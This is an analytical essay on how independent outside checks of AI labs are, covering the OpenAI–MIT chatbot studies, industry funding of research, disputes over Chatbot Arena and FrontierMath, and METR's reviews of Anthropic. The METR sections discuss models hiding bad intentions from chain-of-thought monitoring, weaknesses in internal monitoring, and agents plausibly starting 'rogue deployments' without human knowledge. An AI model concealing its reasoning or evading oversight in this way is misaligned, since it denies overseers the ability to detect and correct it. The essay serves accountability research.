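OpenAI did the other study on its own platform. Its staff wrote 25 classifiers, which are prompts for having a language model check a conversation for one narrow feature, such as the chatbot calling the user "honey". They ran these on more than 3 million conversations, which no person read. They also surveyed users, who sent 4,076 replies, and tracked about 6,000 heavy users of advanced voice mode for three months.

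Most of these heavy users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. But in the top tenth, emotional signals appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. Users who called ChatGPT a friend in the survey also triggered the classifiers more often, which is some evidence that the classifiers measure something real.

The two studies were most useful in combination. In a preliminary set of 398,707 conversations from OpenAI's logs, most classifiers fired between three and ten times as often in voice chats as in text chats. MIT needed the logs to spot this pattern, but the logs alone could not establish whether voice makes people emotional. The trial, in which the researchers chose the mode, showed no clear sign that it does, so Phang and colleagues infer that people looking for emotional engagement tend to choose voice.

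But the division of labour left the outsiders with the half that was less able to find rare, severe harm. Suppose that one user in 10,000 suffers a serious crisis because of the chatbot. The chance that a trial of 981 people contains no such case is

0.9999⁹⁸¹ ≈ 91%.

ChatGPT had over 400 million weekly users at the time, so the same rate would mean about 40,000 people. Only the platform's records could reveal such a problem, and MIT's role in the platform study was to advise on the survey questions.

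The joint post made MIT's role look larger than it was. It attributed the trial to "the team from the MIT Media Lab", but according to the companion paper's statement of contributions, OpenAI and MIT authors collaborated closely on its design, running and analysis. That statement does not cover who could have stopped publication. The post also describes an analysis of "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions". The paper reports 3 million conversations and roughly 36 million automated classifications of them, so the post's figure seems to count each conversation about a dozen times.

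Outsiders can recheck the methods more easily than the results. The partners registered the trial's questions in advance and put the classifier prompts online, where another company or a researcher with a collection of chats could use them. But OpenAI validated the classifiers on a small set of internal examples, and its automated process kept only the labels, so an outsider would need OpenAI's cooperation to find out how often the classifiers were wrong about real users. Fang and colleagues explain that, for the trial, OpenAI removed personal data from the conversations before passing them to MIT. This was a sensible protection for participants, and it also meant the academics worked from a copy the company had prepared.

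Academics can run some experiments like this without an AI lab's help. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* reports a randomised trial that Guingrich and Graziano, both at Princeton, ran themselves.

### What OpenAI did with the findings

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the study led OpenAI's safety researchers to think the company should nudge people in very long sessions to take a break, but the researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team. Three employees told the reporters that some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorously designed. OpenAI took up the idea only months later, after reports of how badly some users had been affected.

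The colleagues were right that a correlation among 981 volunteers does not prove that long sessions harm anyone. But a reminder to take a break is easy to add and remove, so it hardly needs the standard of proof that a medical journal would require. OpenAI could also have gathered better evidence by testing the reminder on a random sample of consenting users.

The papers also appeared at an unfortunate time, in the same month that OpenAI's executives were receiving strange emails from users who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The trial had run the previous autumn, so it could not have detected the effects of changes OpenAI made to the chatbot afterwards. The Meta experiments had the same limitation.

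The same MIT lab later tested a newer OpenAI model on conversations that imitated mental health crises. It found a significant improvement, but the model still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. So the lab was willing to report a weakness after working with OpenAI, even on the subject of their joint study. On the evidence so far, the partnership has been better at finding and reporting faults than at getting them fixed. Nobody outside the company could make it respond, and the employees who wanted a response ranked below the people who made the product decision.

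### $50 million for fifteen institutions

OpenAI announced the university programme in *Introducing NextGenAI* (2025) on 4 March 2025, 17 days before the joint post with MIT. It committed $50 million in research grants, computing funds and API access to its models, with the stated aim of using AI to speed up research and improve education. The founding members include Caltech, the California State University system, Duke, Harvard, Howard and MIT, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches NextGenAI consortium with 15 research institutions and $50M in funding* (2025). An equal split among the 15 institutions would give each about $3.3 million, part of it in OpenAI's own services.

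Two members have described what they expect to get. The University of Georgia's *UGA joins NextGenAI consortium to accelerate AI innovation, education* mentions new applications of AI and hands-on experience for students. The terms in the University of Michigan's *U-M, OpenAI launch partnership to expand AI research* sound fairly generous, since the university can buy computing power from any provider and OpenAI's research grants go to its faculty. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at Michigan, says the research that the partnership will showcase includes the "societal implications" of AI.

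A professor could presumably use such a grant to study ChatGPT's faults. But grants, computing and model access do not include access to OpenAI's training records, internal test results or staff, so the professor would see roughly what a paying customer sees. Of the five questions about scope, access, money, publication and action, the programme addresses only money, and the university depends on the lab for that.

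Calling NextGenAI reputational cover on that ground alone would be unfair, because OpenAI presents it as support for research and teaching. It would become cover if OpenAI cited the programme's fifteen partners as evidence that its models are safe. Similar programmes are common in the industry. Meta and Google invite academics to apply for research awards, and Amazon joined the US National Science Foundation in a $20 million programme on fairness in AI.

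MIT's position shows why the two kinds of partnership are hard to keep apart. The university was benefiting from OpenAI's programme when its Media Lab published findings about OpenAI's product. There is no sign that the money affected the trial, and a large university has many funders, but a reader would still want to know that MIT received it.

### How common such ties are

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), the best-known warning about this money, compares technology companies with the tobacco industry. It describes a council that tobacco companies set up to fund independent scientists. By 1986 the council boasted of spending more than $130 million and supporting nearly 2,600 papers. Much of that research was sound, but most of it had nothing to do with the health effects of tobacco. The people in charge, often lawyers, turned down proposals that acknowledged nicotine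 was addictive and paid for work on other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. In a 1990 trial, jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools the council had supported.

Abdalla and Abdalla listed 14 technology companies, including OpenAI, and examined who funded and organised academic conferences. At least two of these companies had been top-tier sponsors of NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, every year since 2015. From 2015 to 2019, all but one of its workshops on ethics or fairness had an organiser who was, or had recently been, affiliated with one of the 14. These counts show that the companies were present, but not that they changed what anyone said. Abdalla and Abdalla concede that they cannot prove intent, since the tobacco industry's motives came out only through litigation. Their comparison with tobacco also relies openly on readers'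 disgust at cigarettes, and I give the counts more weight than the analogy.

A more careful count, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, came out in January 2026. Joseph Bak-Coleman and three colleagues collected 295 papers on social media by 1,210 authors, all from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and their sister journals. They counted a paper as tied to industry if, within the journal's disclosure period of three to five years, any author had taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, worked for one of them, or collaborated with its employees. They searched publication records and lists of awards, then checked every funding and employment tie by hand.

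By this measure, 49% of the papers had a tie, but only 20% had one that a reader could find in the published article, so about three-fifths of the papers with ties gave no sign of them. Of the 227 papers that explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

The 49% figure is easy to misread. Only 21% of the individual authors had a tie, and one is enough to mark a whole paper. If ties were spread at random, a paper with four authors would have at least one tied author

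1 − 0.79⁴ ≈ 61%

of the time. The definition is also broad. It covers the academics who worked with Meta on the 2020 election, although they refused payment, and it would cover the MIT authors of the chatbot trial if OpenAI were on the list.

When the researchers checked public records against journal editors' CVs, however, the records revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded those editors. The true share of papers with company ties could therefore be well above 49%.

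The top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration, and authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had such ties. About a third of the 80 academic editors had a tie at some point, and editors with a current one handled 35% of the papers that had an academic editor. None of the published papers disclosed this. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that 80% of the papers had an author, editor or reviewer with a tie, assuming that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who agreed to be named.

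### From ties to bias

None of these numbers shows that a company changed a result. Research on drug trials offers better evidence on that question because it can compare sponsored and unsponsored tests of similar treatments. Bak-Coleman and colleagues instead compared the topics studied by academics with and without company ties. They sorted the papers into five groups according to the sources they cited. Ties were unusually common in work on why people share misinformation, which often tests how individuals respond to false headlines, but unusually rare in work on platform dynamics, the group most likely to reveal harm from the platforms' own design.

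That fits the worry that companies steer attention away from their products and toward their customers. The other three groups fit it less well. Papers on mental health had about the average share of ties, although few subjects are more awkward for a social media company. The groups were also small, with 31 to 82 papers each.

Even a clear difference between topics would have two explanations. Funding might persuade academics to change subject, or companies might fund people who already prefer the convenient one. An invented example shows how much the second can do without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 50 researchers study users' behaviour and 50 study platform design, and each publishes one paper a year. A company then funds 40 of those who study users and 10 of those who study design, and each funded researcher publishes two papers instead of one:

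users' behaviour: 40 × 2 + 10 × 1 = 90 papers

platform design: 10 × 2 + 40 × 1 = 60 papers

Papers on users' behaviour rise from 50% to 60% of the total, and the company has funded 89% of them, compared with 33% of the papers on design. The literature now covers users more and the product relatively less, even though every researcher has kept the same topic and reported every result honestly. Neither reviewing the papers one by one nor a rule against interfering with results would catch this shift.

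Success may also lead to funding, because companies want to work with prominent academics, who publish more. Tied papers attract roughly twice as much attention as untied ones, which might reflect the companies' publicity, the fame of the authors or simply better data. To separate these explanations, someone would have to follow researchers from before their first grant and compare them with similar applicants who were turned down, using lists that Meta and Google hold.

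Disclosure would at least let readers judge for themselves. Abdalla and Abdalla consider it too weak and favour "sequestration", ending or severely cutting financial relationships between companies and the academics who study them. Applied to AI labs, sequestration would have a serious drawback if it covered joint research, because it would have ruled out the MIT trial along with the grants. A narrower rule would let academics accept data and specially configured models from a lab while getting their funding elsewhere, as the team that worked with Meta tried to do.

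## Two benchmarks and the labs they measured: Chatbot Arena and FrontierMath

Academics and nonprofits also examine AI labs' products by building benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Most benchmarks are sets of questions with known answers, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. A score can mislead if the model has already been exposed to the answers. SiliconANGLE (2026) lists this problem among the reasons benchmarks measure quality inaccurately.

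Readers have grounds to discount a lab's tests of its own models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites research showing that outside tests often produce much lower scores than developers report. A high score from an outside body is therefore worth more to the lab, and it works as an endorsement even if that body meant only to measure the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite Chatbot Arena's ranking when they launch models, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). In early 2025, critics questioned the terms behind two such endorsements, one from Chatbot Arena, which began as a project of Berkeley researchers, and the other from FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems written for the nonprofit Epoch AI.

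### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

Chatbot Arena opened in May 2023. A visitor types any question, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Visitors keep writing new questions, so in principle a lab cannot memorise the test.

Counting wins would be unfair, because a model that faced weak opponents would win more often. The Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a strength β and sets the chance that model i beats model j at

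P(i beats j) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(βj − βi)).

Software finds the model strengths that best fit all the recorded votes and converts them to a scale like the one used for chess ratings. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes against its rival, and one with a 17-point lead about 52%. The method assumes that each rating comes from a fair sample of the model's matches.

### Private testing before Llama 4

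*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed that labs had a way around that assumption. The Arena let them test unreleased models under code names such as "goose" and "jerky". From January to March 2025 the researchers collected 5,864 matches from the site and asked each anonymous model who had trained it. They attributed 27 hidden models to Meta, 10 to Google, several to Amazon and none to academic labs. Meta's 27 all appeared in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and another 16 on the Arena's separate image leaderboard brought its total to 43. Models do not always identify themselves reliably, and the researchers could not attribute 14 of them. The abstract later published by the NeurIPS conference attributes the 27 variants only to "one provider".

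A lab could release whichever variant had the best private score and leave the other scores unpublished. Singh and colleagues suspect that this explains some quick changes at the top of the leaderboard. Google took first place on November 14, 2024, OpenAI took it on November 20, and Google retook it on November 21, with hardly enough time between changes to develop a new model.

Labs also got data from the Arena because they could keep the questions visitors asked their models. Google's models received an estimated 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. To test how much this data helps, the researchers trained a small model on a mixture that was 70% Arena material. Its win rate against a rival model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its score on a general knowledge test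 fell slightly. A lab can apparently make its model much better at Arena questions without improving it in general. However, another AI model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment doesn't show how far human voters would have agreed.

Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI lab with models on the leaderboard. They started the study after noticing that the Arena seemed to show one of Cohere's models less often than rivals' models. Cohere had an interest in the findings, but that has no bearing on the count of hidden models.

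Meta also entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick on the public leaderboard that differed from the one it released, so anyone who chose Maverick for its Arena score was relying on the score of a different model. In a statement reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025), the Arena's operators said Meta "should have made it clearer" that this version was customised to appeal to human voters. They published more than 2,000 of its matches and added the released model to the site. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has since said that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks (*The Benchmark Trap*, 2026).

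### What the best of several is worth

Estimates of the gain from choosing among variants vary widely. Singh and colleagues report in their summary that testing 10 variants adds about 100 points, but in their main text that testing 20 adds about 50. Both figures come from simulations. The operators, who by then called the project LMArena, objected that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

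In a small experiment on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the operators that they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, each with a margin of error of about ±21 points, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins overlap and the difference is ordinary noise. But a lab that published only the higher score would still benefit from that noise.

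A margin of 21 points implies a standard error of about 11 points, roughly what 1,000 votes would give. Suppose a lab tests several identical copies, and their errors are independent and normally distributed. The best score will then exceed the true rating by an average of

2 copies: 0.56 × 11 ≈ 6 points

27 copies: 2.00 × 11 ≈ 22 points.

The multipliers are the average highest value among 2 and 27 draws from a standard normal distribution. Suppose a rival lab has a model that is really 15 points better and tests it once. If both labs tested once, the weaker model would come out ahead about 17% of the time. If the weaker lab publishes the best of 27 scores, that rises to about 70%, even though every vote is honest and neither model has improved. A lab can benefit from selection in the same way by hiring three evaluators and publishing only one clean report.

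The same arithmetic gives a result close to LMArena's figure. With 3,000 votes per copy, the standard error falls to about 6.3 points, and the best of 50 copies gains 2.25 × 6.3 ≈ 14 points. So the two sides disagree less about statistics than about whether a lab's variants are alike.

The variants a lab tests usually aren't identical. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. A lab that picks the higher score benefits from luck, but the score also reflects any real preference among voters. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help labs find their best models. That is fair for readers who want to know which chatbot people enjoy using, but less reassuring for those who take the ranking as a measure of general ability, as the customised version of Maverick illustrates.

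Outsiders cannot simply subtract the advantage, because they know neither how many variants a lab tried nor how similar those variants were. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) studied benchmarks with fixed questions, where similar variants tend to make the same mistakes and so give a lab fewer chances at a lucky score. In its scenarios, 27 related variants are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones. Similarity probably reduces the advantage less on the Arena, where each variant faces different questions and voters. Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden attempts a lab could have made before its published lead was no longer convincing. One lead of about three standard errors held up under every adjustment they displayed.

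Few leads are that large. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of adjacent models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a separate ranking, and in 391 the gap was too small to be statistically meaningful, even without any hidden testing. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) adds that luck inflates the top scores even when every lab enters one model once, because sorting by score moves models with favourable errors up the list. Private testing therefore increases this inflation, but only for the labs that use it.

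### The operators' reply and the company that followed

LMArena denied having a secret policy or favourites. It said it had published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024 and that any lab could enter as many models as the system could handle. It also accused the researchers of undercounting open models, whose true share it put at 40.9%. The paper's two categories of open models add up to 38.6% of the data, so the disagreement on that point was small.

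The operators had first answered on social media that they published only the score of the model a lab released. Willison was disappointed because this skipped the paper's main point, which was that a lab could still see its scores before deciding what to release, and so make sure the best one was published.

LMArena's better argument was that the bias fades as new votes come in. This is correct for the part that comes from luck. In the example above, the best of 27 copies starts with 1,000 votes and an unearned 22 points. Another 3,000 votes would reduce the advantage to about

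22 × 1,000 ÷ 4,000 ≈ 6 points.

But labs cite their rankings in launch announcements, when the advantage is largest.

The project changed its rules. LMArena promised that if a lab had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, goes further and labels a score "preliminary" whenever the votes date from before the model's release. To have a model ranked before its official release, a lab must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that the project had quietly stopped showing 205 of 243 models while listing only 47 as retired.

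These rules deal with the Maverick problem and warn readers about early scores. However, a lab may still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw any they choose. Singh and colleagues had asked the operators to publish every score permanently and to limit each lab to, for example, three variants at a time, but the policy includes neither measure.

The project has become a large business. Its founders incorporated it in April 2025, the month the critical paper appeared. The University of California's investment office co-led the first funding round, of $100 million, and LMArena promised a "neutral, trustworthy platform". In September it began selling evaluations to companies, including the labs it ranks. The Next Web reports that these sales were running at $100 million a year by June 2026. In October investors valued the company, now called Arena, at $3.1 billion, according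 to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

Nobody has shown that a customer bought a better ranking. But Arena now has a commercial reason to keep the labs happy, and the university system where the project began has invested in the company. At the time of the October funding, Arena released an Alignment Index, meant to measure how AI departs from human values in real use. If labs start citing that index as evidence of safety, it will be more important for readers to know who paid Arena and how many variants each lab tried.

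### FrontierMath and the undisclosed client

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, announced FrontierMath in November 2024. It consisted of original problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. More than 60 mathematicians contributed. They signed confidentiality agreements and had to keep the problems out of emails and online editors. The technology site Ars Technica reported that the problems stayed unpublished so that AI companies could not train on them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it had solved about 25% of the problems.

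A new version of the FrontierMath paper appeared the same day and thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". The four earlier versions had not mentioned the company. A month later, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out the change and said that many contributors had known nothing about it.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned the benchmark's 300 core problems. It could see the problems and solutions, except that Epoch would withhold the solutions to a planned "holdout" set of 50 problems. Epoch could test any lab's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with others. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the November announcement but received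 only ahead of the o3 launch. Even in December, Epoch did not explain that OpenAI owned the problems and had the solutions.

So Epoch could publish a bad score for OpenAI's models but could not tell readers who had paid for the test. An evaluator is in a similar position if its agreement with a lab lets it publish its findings but not disclose the agreement's terms.

OpenAI's contract only partly explains the silence. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied to the LessWrong post that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access to the data. But Epoch later said that it had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. It had told only some of them, unsystematically and without naming the company, so Epoch itself was responsible for many not knowing that a lab was involved. Besiroglu accepted that Epoch should have made openness with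 contributors a condition of the deal.

Epoch had a financial reason to accept such terms. One commenter used its job advertisements to estimate that FrontierMath had cost between $400,000 and $2 million, a small sum for OpenAI. Epoch says it had approached several possible funders before reaching the agreement.

### The verbal promise and the 50 held-out problems

Besiroglu also disclosed that OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train its models on the problems. Other commenters urged Epoch to get the promise in writing. A contributor doubted this would help much, since outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had kept its promise, and developers sometimes train on test material without noticing. A written promise would at least have given Epoch something to enforce if an employee later revealed a breach.

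A lab with access to a benchmark can exploit it without training on the problems. It can test many experimental versions of a model on them and keep the changes that raise the score, so the benchmark still helps to shape the model. This bothered some commenters more than the risk of cheating, because they thought contributors had meant to help the world track dangerous capabilities and had instead given OpenAI a tool for increasing them. OpenAI staff denied that the company had used FrontierMath to guide o3's development.

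Epoch's safeguard against both kinds of misuse was the holdout set. If a model did well on the problems OpenAI could see in full but badly on the others, that would suggest misuse. But the set was not ready when OpenAI announced its score of 25%. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote in January that Epoch was still developing the set and had not verified the score. He personally thought the score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

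Fifty problems are also too few to reliably detect modest inflation of a score. A model that can solve 25% of such problems would get between 7 and 18 of the 50 right about 95% of the time. If o3 had memorised its answers and solved only two or three held-out problems, the test would have exposed it. But if access had raised its score from a true 18% to 25%, it would probably solve about nine held-out problems, which is well within that range. The held-out problems would also need to match the rest in difficulty, or a gap between the scores would prove little.

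Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to publish the same information unprompted. As a result, Our World in Data, a site that publishes statistics on global problems, now states alongside the scores that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and that the benchmark tests OpenAI's own models. But Epoch did not promise to refuse similar deals, and OpenAI had already commissioned a harder set of problems. An Epoch employee said on LessWrong that the organisation's next benchmark, on computer use, would probably stay private and under Epoch's control, but declined to commit Epoch to that.

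### What the two disputes mean for the scores

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* discusses the two cases together as failures of independence and transparency. *The Benchmark Trap* treats both as signs that rich institutions use benchmarks for their own ends, though it concedes that deliberate misconduct is hard to prove. The two cases affect the scores in quite different ways.

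When a lab chooses which Arena result becomes public, the published score is too high on average, even if the lab says nothing false. This is a reason to mark down any early score from a lab that tests many variants. It doesn't show that Llama 4 was a poor model or that Meta would have ranked much lower with a single entry. Singh and colleagues never saw the hidden models' final scores, so they could not calculate how much Meta gained.

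OpenAI's secrecy about being Epoch's client for FrontierMath affected how much trust o3's score deserved, though not the score itself. People thought an independent body had written a secret test, but OpenAI owned the questions, had most of the answers, and had run and scored the o3 test itself. Until Epoch could run its own test, OpenAI benefited from having Epoch's name attached to a result Epoch had not checked, which comes close to reputational cover. Epoch's freedom to publish its own results kept the arrangement from being permanent cover.

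Late disclosure is also easier to repair. Epoch could explain the terms in a single post and retest the model on fresh problems. On the Arena, new votes slowly correct the winner's rating, but they don't show how many variants lost. Arena has that number for every model it tested before release and could publish it next to the score on launch day.

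## METR's reviews of Anthropic, 2025 to 2026

Epoch AI could publish OpenAI's scores on FrontierMath, but at first it could not tell readers who had paid for the problems. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has been able to say far more about its own position under its agreements with Anthropic. Between October 2025 and November 2026 it published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company makes its case about how dangerous its models are and how well it contains the danger. Each time, METR explained what Anthropic could remove from the review, so outsiders can see how the terms changed as METR gained more access.

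### Early pilots and a disclaimer

METR began as ARC Evals, a team within the Alignment Research Center, and took its present name in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*. Some people took its early tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude to mean that it audited the labs, which METR denied. It described the tests as informal pilots, done under confidentiality agreements and without the access needed for a proper evaluation, and said it had never meant to claim that it provided meaningful oversight.

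Some people had assumed that METR had an official role at every lab and would warn them of anything alarming. If METR had not corrected that assumption, they would have taken its silence as reassurance about models it had barely examined. METR also thought that the labs' reluctance to share access and information limited this work more than its own capacity did.

### Checking Anthropic's account of itself

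In August 2025 Anthropic gave METR a draft report on "sabotage risk" from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning the risk that a model acting on its own contributes to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), published that October, was based mostly on documents, including the full report, a critique by another Anthropic team and samples of test data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but thought Opus 4 could in theory reason towards harmful ends without writing any of that reasoning down.

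METR's most productive step was to ask Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions in writing, including one about the model's chain of thought. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them, which would falsely reassure anyone who reads its chain of thought. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Outsiders could not have caught the mistake from the published text.

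METR had less success checking whether the other answers were true. It got permission to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's answers, and Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers. By publication, METR had interviewed one person, whose account matched the answers. METR could not publish the answers or directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer models.

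Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the passages it planned to black out. METR used four criteria:

- the nature and extent of the redactions
- whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them
- whether they struck a fair balance between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in openness
- whether any missing material affected METR's disagreements with the report.

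METR found the 2025 redactions justified on balance. It also got Anthropic to tell readers that METR had seen an estimate of the growth in computing power, because METR's view of the model's abilities partly depended on that estimate.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covers a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and applies the same criteria to five redactions. METR accepted all five, but thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside, and should have cited operational security as well as public safety as the reason for another redaction.

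This gives readers an outside reviewer who has seen both the redacted and unredacted versions. But the criteria apply only to material Anthropic wrote into its report and then redacted, so a lab could keep an awkward fact out of this review by never including it in the report. METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have included other information it had shared privately.

METR also dropped or softened some objections after Anthropic answered them privately. It had been concerned about how far Anthropic's training tasks might reward a model for seeking power. Anthropic sent results from an automated scan of the tasks, admitted that the scan had failed on 4% of them, and said that staff had done a basic check of those. METR then downgraded its objection from "significant" to "minor". That seems a sensible response to new evidence, but readers cannot check it because the evidence was in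 private correspondence. METR did mark where this had happened and list the objections it dropped after Anthropic revised its report.

### A survey of sixteen employees

METR's sharpest criticism during this period was of how Anthropic had ruled out the danger that Opus 4.6 could automate scientific research, including AI research. Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Three thought this likely and two thought it already possible. Anthropic followed up with those five, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

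In March METR objected that employees might have felt pressure to change their answers. By May it had seen the questions, and its criticisms in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) were more damaging. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 40% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 1%. Employees could also see from the survey's title and opening lines that Anthropic would use it to decide whether to rule the danger out.

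One of the five had never directly answered the question at all. METR (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no. The accurate result was that 15 people, some of them after a follow-up conversation, put the chance below 50%. Even if those 15 were a random sample of the staff, a result of 0 out of 15 would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with as many as

1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 18%

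of all employees believing that the model met the threshold.

METR concluded that Anthropic's conclusion was right but its evidence was inadequate. METR relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the fact that, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research. Evidence from public use is available only for models that a lab has already released. If METR had been reviewing a model that Anthropic used only internally, it would have had much less evidence to make up for a weak survey.

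Anthropic had the right to redact both spring reviews and to veto the publication of either one. METR disclosed this and said it wanted future agreements to cover redactions only. Anthropic had also allowed METR to say publicly, from the start, that a review was under way. That permission weakened the veto, because readers could have suspected one if the review never appeared. Anthropic did not use the veto, and the only redaction made one minor point in the March review less revealing. In March METR also reported several new weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring, which a METR staff member had spent three weeks testing.

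### Four companies at once

METR used a different procedure for its Frontier Risk Report. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, it assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wrote a private report for each company, the company approved which non-public details METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have made such a deployment highly robust against the companies' countermeasures.

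METR openly acknowledged the compromises it made. A company could drop out silently at any point before it approved disclosures, so readers cannot tell whether four or five companies started, and they can infer less from a company's absence. METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

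METR itself links these choices to its need for good working relations with the companies. That admission is better evidence than any critic has produced that an evaluator's need for access affects what it publishes, although a careful editor might have cut the same claims anyway.

### New terms in the autumn

Amodei's September pledge went well beyond document review. In the passage Gyges quotes, he proposed that every leading AI company give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to verify that it kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process and the finished models. He committed Anthropic to this immediately, whatever other companies did. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. A pledge to work with an auditor leaves open what the auditor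 may see and publish, so much depended on the terms that followed.

Anthropic announced the arrangement on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave six METR staff employee-like access to its internal tools and systems, along with equipment and workspace. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings but kept a right to require narrow redactions.

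Anthropic's other evaluators, including Accenture and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. A favourable report from either would therefore deserve less weight than one from METR, even if the work were equally good. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Evaluators who work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment can be only partly independent of it operationally.

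METR's next review, on 20 October, still came under the old terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report, and the company could have vetoed the result. The review covered misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic had raised its estimate of the resulting catastrophic risk from "very low" in February to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

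Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was probably "low", mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic redacted nothing from METR's review, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication.

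This is the best evidence that METR will publish findings Anthropic would not welcome. It also means that METR's reassurance will not last long, because limited capability is the one reason for low risk that further progress will remove.

METR's two reviews of the August report did not cover another serious disclosure in it. Anthropic has filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web, they did not run on 133 million chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. METR had said in its May review that it lacked expertise in biological and chemical weapons, so leaving that section to others was reasonable. But anyone who had heard only that METR reviewed the August report might assume that it had examined the filters too.

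### The assessment of 5 November

The first product of METR's deeper access was its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It examines how much faster Anthropic is improving its models, and how much of the increase comes from using AI to do the research. If AI speeds up the development of better AI, progress could become too fast for people to check.

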